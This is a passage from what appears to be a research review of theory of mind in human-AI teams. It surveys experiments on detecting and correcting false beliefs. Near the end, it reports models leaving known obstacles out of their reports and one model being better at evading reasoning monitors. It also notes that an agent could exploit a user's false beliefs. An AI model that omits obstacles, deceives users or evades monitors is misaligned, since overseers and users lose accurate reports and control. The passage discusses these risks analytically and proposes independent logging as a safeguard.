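Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, built a program called ToMCAT to work out which player had the different key. It uses a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies how likely each value of a variable is, given the variables it depends on.

ToMCAT gets two kinds of evidence: when a victim is in a player's field of view, and when a player places marker 1 or 2. It doesn't use speech or the players' movements around the building. It works as follows:

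1. When a victim appears on a player's screen, it assumes that the player notices.
2. It assumes that the player keeps the victim in mind for about five seconds.
3. When the player places a marker, it compares the choice with what each key would recommend.
4. It updates the probability that each player has the different key, given that exactly one of them does.

Suppose players follow their own key 80% of the time. At first, each has a one-in-three chance of having the different key. One of them sees a regular victim and places marker 1. This is four times as likely if that player has the different key, so the probability that they have it rises from 33% to 67%. If they do the same again, the probability rises to 89%. The real model also allows for the team having agreed on one key, in which case a player may stop following their own.

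ToMCAT identified the right player in 65% of 52 missions, compared with 33% for guessing. In another 12 missions, it scored 41%, while people who watched them scored 33%. The difference is only one mission (five against four), which is weak evidence that ToMCAT is better.

Most of ToMCAT's mistakes came from missions in which players rarely used the markers or gave them a meaning of their own. One player used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble. Because ToMCAT detected no victims nearby, it counted these markers as evidence that marker 2 meant "no victim here" in that player's key. The task was also easier because ToMCAT had the information that exactly one player had a different key. In most real teams, an observer wouldn't know whether anyone was misinformed. Soares and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could step in once it is confident about a false belief, but they didn't test this.

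### Six AI observers against people

Freeman and colleagues compared six AI observers, each from a different research group, with two or three people on each question. They used 24 missions and asked about four things:

- the team's final score
- which part of the building each player's map showed in detail
- which marker key each player had
- whether a player would enter a room after seeing a marker left by someone with a different key

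The last question resembles the Sally-Anne test, because the observer has to predict what someone will do because of a false belief.

People did better than all six AI observers on all four questions, and their lead was larger on the two about markers. However, the 24 missions probably include the 12 in which Soares and colleagues found people no better than chance at identifying the keys, so the lead on that question may not be reliable. People and AI observers also had different evidence, since people watched video and heard the team talk, while the AI observers worked from data recorded by the game. All six systems date from 2021, so these results are a poor guide to what current AI could do.

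The AI observers became better at identifying the marker keys as a mission went on, but not at identifying the maps. Players often ignored their maps, so having different maps may have had little effect on their behaviour. A belief that doesn't affect behaviour is hard to detect, but also less likely to cause trouble.

### Does an observer's advice help?

In a later Minecraft experiment from the same research programme, AI advisors sent messages to teams during missions. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that the 13 teams with the researchers' own advisor had the lowest mission scores. Those teams also tended to have weaker gaming skills, and their advisor intervened less often than any other. A human advisor didn't significantly improve performance either.

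The advisor tracked general qualities such as coordination and motivation, but had no model of the task or of who believed what about it, so this was not a test of correcting false beliefs.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, analysed 2,067 messages from all the AI advisors. Some were about players' beliefs or needs, such as a message telling a player to ask for help with a victim. Teams placed more markers when one advisor sent a larger share of these messages, and removed more markers when another advisor did. Removing markers can keep shared information up to date. But the statistics imply only 13 or 14 teams per advisor, and the researchers tested many possible relationships, so some of the ones they found may be due to chance. They didn't measure whether any message corrected a second-order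 false belief.

### Tracking beliefs in conversation

People's speech can be better evidence of their beliefs than their movements. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, studied six conversations from the Cooperative Remote Search Task (CReST), in which a director with a partly incorrect map guides a searcher through a building over an audio link. The conversations contain 1,142 utterances in total and have video from a camera on the searcher's head.

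After each utterance, annotators recorded any change in what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, their goals and commitments, and what they both believed. Suppose the director asks whether there is a filing cabinet ahead and the searcher says yes. The searcher believes there is one, and each now thinks the other believes it too.

Two people made these records from the conversations alone, then again with the video. The second version served as the answer key. Three language models also made records from the transcripts, and a language model then compared each record with the key. These are the discrepancies it reported across all six conversations:

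| Record made by | Contradictions | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | False beliefs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 18 | 1,238 |
| Gemma 8.5B | 813 | 1 | 446 | 5 | 1,265 |
| People without video | 958 | 383 | 233 | 3 | 1,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 25 | 3,396 |

An unsupported belief is one that the answer key neither confirms nor contradicts. The false beliefs here are errors in the record, such as listing the wrong box in a room, not necessarily mistakes by the searcher or director.

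The comparison in which people seem to do worse than two of the models is unfair, because each model checked its own record while Claude checked the people's. The researchers reviewed the first conversation and found that 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported were real, as were 79% of Gemma's and 73% of Claude's, but only 52% of those Claude reported in the people's record. If these rates held throughout, people had about 830 real discrepancies, Gemma 1,000, o3-mini 1,080 and Claude 2,460. People would then be closest to the key, although this correction leaves out any discrepancies the models failed to report.

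Even people who heard everything often differed from the key, partly because the video showed things nobody mentioned. All three models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

The records include second-order beliefs, but the published counts don't separate them from the rest, so it isn't clear how well the models tracked them. The answer key is also less certain for these beliefs, because a head camera shows where the searcher is, but annotators have to judge what the director thinks the searcher believes. The study used existing recordings, so it couldn't test whether detecting a mistake would have helped the team.

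### Can discrepancies predict trouble?

In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) looked for the same four kinds of discrepancy in the talk of 20 pairs playing a video game. In each pair, the spotter received written descriptions of targets but couldn't see far. The photographer had powerful binoculars but relied on the spotter to say what to look for. Each pair played four eight-minute rounds.

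A language model found 1,447 discrepancies, ranging from 44 to 176 per pair. Most were omissions, where one partner lacked information that the other had. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz predicted each pair's total in the fourth round by averaging its totals from the first three. Predicted and actual totals correlated at 0.56, so the predictions account for about 31% of the variation between pairs.

This predicts later discrepancies, not how well a pair performs. The researchers caution that it may only reflect that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. They compared task scores for only two pairs, which is too few to show that discrepancies predict performance. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 and the other scored 5. The researchers also didn't try correcting any discrepancies.

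*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes a measure of how well people model their teammates' minds, based on what they tell each other. After the first quarter of a team's communication, this measure explained 8% of the variation in final performance. In simulations, interventions by an AI agent raised performance by 4%. But the measure rates a general ability and doesn't identify particular false beliefs.

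Counting discrepancies about the task would also miss Ana's mistake. She and Ben both believe that the part is on shelf B, so their beliefs about it don't conflict and neither lacks the information. To find the mistake, an observer has to compare what Ana thinks Ben believes with what Ben actually believes. The CReST records have entries for both, but the researchers compared them with the answer key, not with each other.

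### Stepping in when plans conflict

*Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* (Zhang, 2024) describes TARS, a coordinator developed at MIT that watches for misunderstandings that could make a team fail. TARS models what each member thinks the plan is, and what each thinks the others think it is. It starts with a set of possible beliefs, updates their probabilities as people act, and estimates the risk of failure. It steps in only if that risk is above a chosen limit.

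In the storeroom example, suppose TARS estimates an 80% chance that Ana didn't notice Ben at the window. If she didn't, she and Ben will go to different shelves. With a risk limit of 10%, TARS would tell Ana that Ben is going to shelf B. If the chance were 5%, it would say nothing.

MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes a simulated test of an AI assistant called TARS, in which a robot had to match a container to the drink a person had chosen. When the robot misunderstood what the person intended, TARS corrected it, and the robot chose the right container. TARS can only consider beliefs that its designers listed in advance, so it could miss a misunderstanding they didn't expect. Because it coordinates from outside the team, it also doesn't have to detect false beliefs about itself, which an AI teammate might have to do.

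Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Socratic* that nobody had evaluated TARS with human team members. They tested their own AI coach with 60 people, each working with a robot partner on two online tasks. In one task, the partners had to carry three boxes to a truck. Each box took both of them to lift, they could see only part of the area, and they couldn't communicate.

The coach could see everything. It inferred which box each partner was heading for and paused the task to suggest a better plan if

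*g*(best plan) − *g*(current intentions) > *c* + *δ*

Here *g* is the expected score, *c* is the penalty for interrupting and *δ* is an extra margin. In the box task, *c* was 1 and *δ* was 5, so the coach interrupted only if it expected to save more than six time steps.

Half of the participants had the coach. In the box task, after deductions for interruptions, teams with the coach averaged 90.8 points and teams without it averaged 78.6. In the other task, a flood rescue, teams with the coach saved an average of 6.1 of the seven victims, compared with 5.3 for teams without it.

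This is good evidence that an AI coach can help a team while it works. But the coach inferred only what each partner intended to do, not what they thought about each other. Its advice was also based on a full view of the task, so it may have helped even if the coach hadn't detected a conflict. To separate these effects, the researchers could have given another group the same kind of advice at random times.

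A coach like this might help Ana and Ben without working out why they were about to miss each other. It would only have to notice that they were heading for different shelves and send them both to shelf B.

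## Can an AI teammate correct what a person wrongly thinks it knows?

An AI teammate probably can in simple settings. In one experiment with 30 people, an AI learner that tracked what its teachers thought it knew got more informative lessons from them. There is less evidence that its corrections changed what they thought it knew.

An AI agent in Ben's place has one advantage over an outside observer because it already has its own beliefs and only has to estimate Ana's view of them.

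### How an omission can mislead

People form expectations of a machine from very little evidence. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) cites studies in which people kept different distances from the same robot depending on how likeable it was or how it moved.

When an AI agent works out of sight, its report may be the only evidence a person has. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a plan against three documents, but one file is missing. The agent checks the other two and reports that it found no conflicts. This is true, but the user will probably assume it read all three. The user then overestimates what the agent knows, as Ana overestimated what Ben knew when she left him a note he never read.

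OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own safety overview, which refers to "known obstacles", so the models had the information and left it out. The tests did not measure what readers concluded from the models' reports, but a reader could easily conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

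OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This remedy is easy to apply because an agent can follow a standing instruction to report obstacles without modelling the user. But if the agent reports every small obstacle, the user may miss the one that matters. A user can also overestimate an agent for reasons unrelated to obstacles.

### Reading a person's expectations from their movements

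A robot could guess what a person expects of it and update that guess based on what the person sees it do, without interrupting them to ask. This works only if the first guess is about right and the robot can tell what the person has seen. Brooks and Szafir therefore proposed using the person's own actions as evidence. For example, someone who expects a robot arm to keep filling the same box may walk close by it, while someone who thinks it might swing round will keep well away.

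To test this, the researchers had 102 people play an online game in which they moved a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to a goal. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed spot or chased the player. The researchers told players which of these to expect and checked that they had understood. A program then tried to infer from each player's moves which behaviour the player expected.

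The program assumes that players favour moves with a higher expected reward:

P(move | expectation) ∝ e^Q

Here Q is the reward a player can expect from the move, given how they think the robot will behave. The program multiplies these probabilities over all the player's moves and picks the expectation that best explains them. Suppose a detour is four times as likely from someone who expects a random or chasing robot as from someone with either of the other two expectations. One detour then raises the probability of each of the first two expectations from 25% to 40% and lowers each of the others to 10%.

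That detour doesn't help the program tell a random robot from a chasing one, and the program often confused the two in the study. It also confused the robot that stood still with the one that headed for a fixed spot, both of which players could safely pass at close range. Overall, it picked the right expectation 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A program that could always tell whether players thought the robot was safe to pass, and then guessed between the two remaining options, would have scored 50%. Modelling players' expectations also did not clearly improve predictions of where they were heading.

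The study shows that people's movements carry some information about what they expect, but it doesn't show that a robot can detect a mistaken expectation, because all the players' expectations were correct. Brooks and Szafir suggested that a robot could look for such mistakes and correct them by communicating, but left this for later work.

### A learner that models its teacher

Callaghan and colleagues built an agent that does both. In their task, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. A rule uses one feature and assigns a different value of it to each bin. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rules.

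The teacher knows the rule and sorts one card at a time. After each card, the learner briefly states what it believes. The teacher tries to end the session once they think the learner is certain of the rule. If the learner isn't certain, the session continues.

It is easy to stop too early. Suppose the teacher sorts only red and blue cards, and the learner has already worked out that colour is what matters. Three rules still fit everything it has seen:

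| Possible rule | What would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Red in bin 1, blue in bin 2 | nothing, because this is the true rule |
| Red in bin 1, green in bin 2 | a green card in bin 1 |
| Green in bin 1, blue in bin 2 | a green card in bin 2 |

The learner needs to see green cards go into both bins. More red and blue cards won't help, but a teacher focused on red and blue may not think to show green ones.

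Callaghan and colleagues consider two habits of thought that could mislead a teacher in this way. One is the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles what one has in mind. Red and blue cards look like good examples of the rule, so the teacher keeps using them and assumes the learner is drawing the right conclusion. The other is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. The teacher expects to hear about red and blue, and may give too little weight to a statement about diamonds, even though it shows the learner is still considering shape.

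The learner uses the interactive POMDP described earlier to keep track of beliefs, but not to plan ahead, which avoids most of the computation. It keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how much the teacher relies on resemblance. After each card, it does the following:

1. It updates its own belief about the rule.
2. It compares the card with the one each model of the teacher would have chosen, and gives more weight to the models that predicted it.
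3. It uses these models to estimate what the teacher thinks it believes.
4. It compares this estimate with its actual belief and decides whether the difference is worth addressing.

For the last step, it gives each possible part φ of the rule a score:

score(φ) = b(φ) Σₘ w(m) bₘ(φ) |b(φ) − bₘ(φ)|

Here b(φ) is the probability that the learner assigns to φ, w(m) is the weight the learner gives to model *m* of the teacher, and bₘ(φ) is what a teacher that fits model *m* thinks b(φ) is.

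For example, the learner might think there is a 50% chance that the rule is about colour. A careful teacher would put the learner's confidence at 60%, and a biased teacher would put it at 95%. If the learner is 80% sure that it has the biased teacher, the score is

0.5 × (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.45) ≈ 0.18

If the AI's confidence is only 20%, the score falls to about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.1, the AI would make a correction only in the first case. The researchers set the actual threshold by experiment.

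Below the threshold, the learner makes a single confidence statement, which starts with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". The statement is about a part of the rule that the learner would gain a lot from settling. Above the threshold, the learner first states what the teacher seems to be teaching, for example "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape". It then adds that something else, such as fill, is still possible, but doesn't mention bias.

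The learner can also make a correction when none is needed, as it did after the fifth card in a simulated session with an unbiased teacher. It thought the teacher was trying to teach that squiggles go in bin 1, when the true rule put diamonds there. By the end, it gave the correct description of this teacher a probability of 90%, compared with 99% in a session with a biased teacher.

### What happened when people taught it

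Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the results for 30, excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three learners, in varying order, and earned up to an extra dollar for ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

One of the three was the second-order learner described above. The other two had no model of the teacher and could only make confidence statements. To keep the amount of feedback similar, the researchers sometimes let them make two statements at once. The "matched" learner did this whenever the second-order model would have made a correction, and the "random" learner did it at random times.

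The main measure was how informative each card was, as a share of the most informative card the teacher could have chosen. After two statements, teachers chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the matched or random learner. Differences this large would each arise by chance less than 0.3% of the time. After one statement, they chose more informative cards for the second-order and matched learners than for the random one, with no significant difference between the first two.

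Callaghan and colleagues take the one-statement result as evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it may have another explanation. The second-order and matched learners make a single statement when the teacher doesn't seem biased, so the next card may well be a good one whatever they say. The random learner makes single statements whether or not the teacher seems biased. The two-statement result is more convincing because the second-order and matched learners both speak twice when the teacher seems biased, so they differ mainly in what they say.

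Even so, the corrections may have helped without changing what teachers thought the learner knew. A teacher can also use a correction to decide what to rule out next, which would help even a teacher who had no false belief about the learner. The researchers asked teachers how well they thought they understood the learner, but didn't check whether the teachers were right.

The closest thing to such a check is how often teachers tried to end the session too soon, because a teacher who does this thinks the learner knows a rule that it doesn't. Teachers did this somewhat less often with the second-order learner, but the difference could be due to chance. They also needed fewer cards to finish with the second-order learner than with the matched learner, but this evidence is weak too because the overall comparison of the three learners wasn't significant.

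The second-order learner made no clear difference to how many surplus cards teachers sorted after it had worked out the rule. It also did not affect how long they thought about each card or how long the session took.

These are the average ratings that teachers gave:

| | Second-order | Matched | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the feedback | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Relevance of the feedback | 3.17 | 3.03 | 2.90 |
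| Confidence that they understood what the learner knew | 2.90 | 2.45 | 2.66 |
| Confidence that it was learning from them | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Confidence that it knew the rule when they tried to stop | 3.23 | 3.18 | 3.02 |

Only the difference in usefulness was significant. Many people wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people tend to teach the second-order learner better without necessarily being aware of it. They think the task may have been too simple to reveal larger effects, since many people found a good way to teach whichever learner they had.

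### Speaking only when it would change an action

The card-sorting learner communicates when the gap between two beliefs is large. A robot can instead check whether the gap would affect what the person does. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022) presents a planner that works this way and tests it on a pasta-making task.

In their example, the robot salts the water and turns on the stove, and the person fetches the pasta and pours it in. The person won't add the pasta until the water is salted and the stove is on. Suppose the robot finishes its part while the person is in another room, then puts the salt away in a cupboard. When the person returns, the planner compares what the robot knows with what the person presumably believes:

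| | What the robot knows | What the person believes | Effect on the person's next action | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | on | on, because they can see it | none | no |
| Salt in the water | yes | no | they wait for the robot to add it | yes |
| Salt container | in the cupboard | on the counter | none | no |

The robot therefore says only that the salt is already in. Without this message, the person would wait for the robot to add the salt, while the robot waited for the pasta.

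To fill in the person's column, the planner divides facts into those people can see for themselves and those they can know only if they saw the action. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that adds sugar to someone's coffee and pushes the cup closer while the person isn't paying attention. When the person looks again, they can see that the cup has moved, but not that there is sugar in it.

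The planner then chooses what to say. It treats a difference in belief as relevant if the difference changes which actions the person can take or what an action would do. If there is a relevant difference, the planner prepares a message for each fact the person is wrong about. It tries the messages one at a time, then in pairs, and so on, until no relevant difference remains.

Favier and colleagues tested the planner on two tasks, making pasta and packing boxes, with 512 starting situations for each. The person and robot began with different beliefs in 87.5% of these situations. An earlier version, which didn't handle such differences during planning, found a workable plan in 22% of cases on average. The new planner always found one, and 62% of its plans included a message. So in at least a quarter of all cases, the robot could safely say nothing even though the two began with different beliefs,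 often because the person would see the truth for themselves.

These tests of planning had no human participants, so the perfect score means only that the plans work if people notice and infer what the planner assumes they do. A real person might come back into the kitchen and not look at the stove.

The planner also assumes that the robot always knows the true state of the world. It therefore can't represent a user who thinks an agent has read a missing file, because in that case the agent itself lacks information. The card-sorting learner is better suited to this kind of mistake because it compares the teacher's view with its own incomplete knowledge.

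The false belief about the salt is first-order, but the same rule can apply to beliefs about the robot. Suppose the person salts the water while the robot seems to be facing the sink, but the robot sees them do it through a second camera. Both know that the water is salted, but the person thinks the robot doesn't know. If salting the water is the robot's job, the person may drop what they are doing to stop it from adding more, so the robot should tell them that it saw. If the robot never handles the salt, the person's mistake doesn't affect the task and the robot can keep quiet.

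### When the person has been away

People often know that a robot has been busy without knowing exactly what it has done. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) extended the planner to handle this uncertainty.

In their main example, a person and a robot are putting cubes into two boxes, and cubes from different tables have to go in different boxes. While the person is away fetching a white cube from another table, the robot puts a red cube in box 1. The person can imagine four places the red cube might be: on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1 or in box 2. Once back, they can see that it isn't on the table or in the robot's hand, but if the boxes are opaque, they still don't know which box the white cube should go in.

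The robot can tell them that box 2 is empty, or wait for them to ask. If it has another cube to put away, it can also save that cube until they return and let them watch where it goes. If the boxes are transparent, it doesn't need to do anything.

Planning for all these possibilities is slow. With three cubes and opaque boxes, the planner took about 16 minutes when the robot could take up to two actions while the person was away, and about three and a half hours when it could take up to four. Shekhar and colleagues intend the method for short, face-to-face tasks. They had tested related software with users, but not this planner's reasoning about beliefs.

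The planner models what the person thinks the robot believes, but assumes this matches what the person believes. Ana doesn't fit this assumption, because she knows the part is on shelf B but thinks Ben believes it is on shelf A. The planner could represent her if she were unsure what Ben had done, but it can't represent her false belief about what Ben thinks.

### Which false beliefs to leave in place

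A robot that speaks only when it would change an action knowingly leaves some false beliefs uncorrected. Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, describe a case in which it could go either way. A robot fetches a mug or a glass, and a person gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks any combination will do. The robot has several ways to make the task succeed:

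| What the robot does | What happens to the person's false belief |
|---|---|
| Waits for the person to pick a drink, then fetches the right container | it remains |
| Announces that they should have coffee, then fetches the mug | it remains |
| Explains which drink goes with which container | the explanation corrects it |

Waiting is the least intrusive option and works as long as the person can go first; otherwise, the robot has to say something.

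A false belief that is harmless now may cause trouble later. Suppose a team loses 1 point in time when the robot explains the person's mistake and 4 points when a drink goes in the wrong container, and there is a 10% chance each day that the mistake will lead to a misplaced drink. Staying silent today loses 0.4 points on average, which is less than explaining would. Over five days, though, the chance of at least one misplaced drink is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so staying silent loses at least 1.6 points on average. A robot that considers one day at a time would stay silent every day.

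The planner that Favier and colleagues built has a similar weakness, since it assesses relevance only at the current stage of the task. They acknowledge this and suggest that the planner could be improved by predicting what people are likely to do later. This could also reduce the number of messages, because the current version sends one whenever a difference changes the person's options, even if it wouldn't affect the outcome.

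False beliefs about what an AI knows may be especially likely to matter later, because people use them to decide what else to trust it with. For example, a user may wrongly think an agent has read a contract that is irrelevant to today's question. If the user asks tomorrow whether the contract rules out a new supplier and the agent replies "I found nothing", the user may conclude that the contract allows it.

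An agent could also use a model of a person's false beliefs to exploit that person. Brooks and Szafir cite work by Gray and Breazeal (2014), who used a second-order model to plan actions that would fool a human competitor. An agent that can estimate what a user thinks the agent has read can work out which gaps in its reading the user needs to hear about and which the user is unlikely to notice.

It may be hard to tell from an agent's report or its written reasoning whether it left something out by accident or on purpose. In the overview that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

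One safeguard is a record that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The planner that Favier and colleagues built already lists a person's suspected false beliefs, so its designers could save that list and let people look at it. For an agent that works with documents, the software that opens files could log each attempt. A user who checked the log would see that the contract never opened, even if the agent's report left this out.

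## Do human-AI teams work better when they model each other's minds?

Giving an AI agent a model of its human partner did not improve the team's results in two controlled experiments with people. People who are better at working out what an AI knows get better results with it, but this evidence is only correlational.

### When the AI models the person

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people cook with an AI agent in a game based on Overcooked. The two shared a ring-shaped kitchen, where they could easily get in each other's way. They made three kinds of burger as orders came in, and the pan caught fire if nobody took the beef off in time. Each burger earned 15 to 25 points, and a wrong or missed order lost 10.

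The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small language model. The model was too slow to choose every move, so the agent followed prewritten rules, which it could override every 25 steps of a 500-step game. One version of the agent also had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 steps, the module reviewed the game and wrote a short note on the person's habits, such as whether they did the most urgent orders first, and on how the agent should adapt.

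The researchers analysed results from 68 people, who each played three games with each version without knowing how the two differed. They also split people into four groups according to who could send messages. The agent wrote messages of up to ten words, while people clicked on ready-made ones such as a request for bread. The table gives the average of each person's best score:

| Who could send messages | People | Without the module | With the module |
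|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to these scores. Averaged over all 68 people, teams scored 0.2 points less with it. But people felt that the agent with the module understood them better. That agent also did slightly more of the work. Using each person's best game may have hidden some benefit, since a module that mainly prevents bad games would hardly change the best score.

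Letting both members of a pair send messages lowered their score by about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger, compared with pairs in which neither could.

### Was the kitchen too hectic?

Time pressure may explain why messaging lowered the scores. People moved with the keyboard but had to send messages with the mouse, which they said added to their work. Most sent fewer than one message per game, though, so the clicking can't have taken long. Reading the agent's messages may have been more of a distraction. Some people also noticed that the agent's messages didn't match its actions, so a person might have left the beef to an agent that never cooked it. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a slower game, the obvious way to test whether time pressure was the cause.

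Time pressure is a less likely explanation for the module's lack of effect with human partners, because at the same pace with a rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. The module may have made less difference with people because they adapt. Someone who sees the agent fetching lettuce can start on the beef, whether or not the agent has a model of them. But each version played only ten games with the rule-based partner, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the module had no effect, so it may not have helped much with either kind of partner.

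Both players could also see everything in the kitchen, including what the other was holding and doing, so only their plans were hidden. Ana's mistake about what Ben had seen could hardly arise there, so the experiment is a weak test of whether modeling a partner's beliefs helps.

### Later tests

*DPMT* (2025) tested another agent in a real-time cooking game and reports a benefit from its theory-of-mind module. But the players in its first experiment with people followed fixed strategies, which made them more like the rule-based partner than like ordinary teammates.

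*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of improving theory of mind in language models. Two used prompts, such as telling the model to take the user's perspective, and two used extra training. All four were applied to Llama-3.1-8B and three to GPT-4o. The methods raised the models' scores on the usual story tests, but none significantly improved how well the models helped simulated users with exam questions, coding or editing. On the exam questions, GPT-4o scored 83.2% unmodified and between 82.6% and 83.4% with the three methods.

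The methods helped more in conversations about emotional problems, where the best of them raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. Gong and colleagues then had 100 people hold such conversations and rank the replies. In the GPT-4o group, people ranked the most popular method first 29% of the time and the unmodified model first 22% of the time. With four versions, random choice would give 25%, and the differences in ranking were not significant.

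An assistant can also learn to predict people's reactions directly. The assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) drafts a reply, predicts what the user will say to it, and revises the draft until it predicts that the user will be satisfied or it reaches its revision limit. It learned this with another language model playing the user, so its predictions may be more accurate for that model than for people.

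None of these tests repeats the kitchen experiment with one of today's strongest models, so a faster agent that understood people better might still raise the team's score.

### Predicting a person who is still learning

A model of someone's habits soon goes out of date if they are still learning the task. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, therefore built an agent that predicts how its partner learns. It uses instance-based learning, a theory in which people judge an option by recalling how similar choices turned out:

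V(a) = Σ Pᵢuᵢ

Here V(a) is the value of option *a*, uᵢ is the outcome of past experience *i*, and Pᵢ is the weight that experience gets. Recent, frequent and similar experiences get more weight. If someone remembers three similar choices that saved 60, 80 and 90 people, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they expect this one to save 72.

In the task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two burning rooms without communicating. The firefighter can hold back the flames for the medic if they choose the same room, but they may then run out of people to rescue. With one set of values for the fire and the distance, the firefighter can rescue 27 people, and the medic can rescue 20 alone or 52 with the firefighter's help:

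| People in each room | Rescued if they split up | Rescued if they go together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 79 |
| 40 | 47 | 40 |

In other rounds, one room is the better choice for each of them whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict anything.

Seow and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The basic agent learns from its own choices and ignores its partner. The predicting agent assumes that its partner is a basic agent, predicts which room that partner will choose, and picks the room that goes best with that choice. Seow and colleagues call these levels 1 and 2, which are orders 0 and 1 in the convention used here. In simulations, pairs with one agent of each kind did best, mainly in rounds where the agents should split up. This is like the matched pairs in the choosing game described earlier.

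The advantage disappeared when people took part. The researchers analysed results from 194 people, each with one of four AI partners. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible payoff to 1 for the best, these were the averages:

| AI partner | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 |
| Basic | 0.65 |
| Predicting | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 0.86 |

The optimal partner's score shows there was plenty of room for improvement. The researchers had even hidden the AI's choices so that people would have to learn in the way the predicting agent assumed.

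One likely problem is that the agent predicted people badly. Even by the end, the learning model matched their choices only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seow and colleagues later adjusted the model to fit each person, which raised the match to 80% early in the task. In a further simulation, the adjusted model improved the predicting agent's results in rounds where the pair should split up. But the simulation replayed people's recorded choices, which couldn't change in response to a different partner, and the researchers had used those same choices to adjust the model. An agent working with someone new would have to fit its model to that person during the task.

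### When the person models the AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used data from 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then with a chatbot. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone got about 56% right. OpenAI's model got 71% right on its own, and Meta's Llama got 39%.

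Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Llama helped nearly as much even though, on its own, it did worse than people and GPT-4o did better. Chang, Anderson and Hofman similarly found in *ChatBench* that a model's accuracy on its own does not predict how accurate people are when they use it.

Comparing raw scores can be misleading, because someone may do better with a chatbot just because they got easier questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different tests. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every person at the same time. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

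P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In this model, a person has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty. Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Suppose two people both have an ability of 0.5 alone, but with AI one has 1.5 and the other has 0.8. On a question of difficulty 1, each has a 38% chance of being right when working alone. With AI, the first person's chance rises to 62% and the second person's to only 45%.

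*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports strong statistical evidence that these abilities are distinct. It also reports that people improved on questions the chatbot couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

People who were better at taking others' perspectives had higher ability when working with AI, but not when working alone. In examples given by Northeastern University, some people typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. They may have wrongly thought that the chatbot could see it, which would be a second-order false belief like Ana's about the unread note, or they may not have thought about whether it could. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and asked it to explain things as if they were 12.

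### Does taking the AI's perspective cause better results?

Riedl and Weidmann didn't assign people to take the chatbot's perspective, so something else could explain why those who did worked better with it. People who write fuller messages may be more patient or have more experience with chatbots. General intelligence is a less likely explanation, because it should also have helped people when they worked alone.

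The researchers also found that the quality of the chatbot's replies varied with changes in the same person's perspective-taking. Stable differences between people can't explain this, but differences between questions might, because someone who understands a question may both describe it better and get a better reply.

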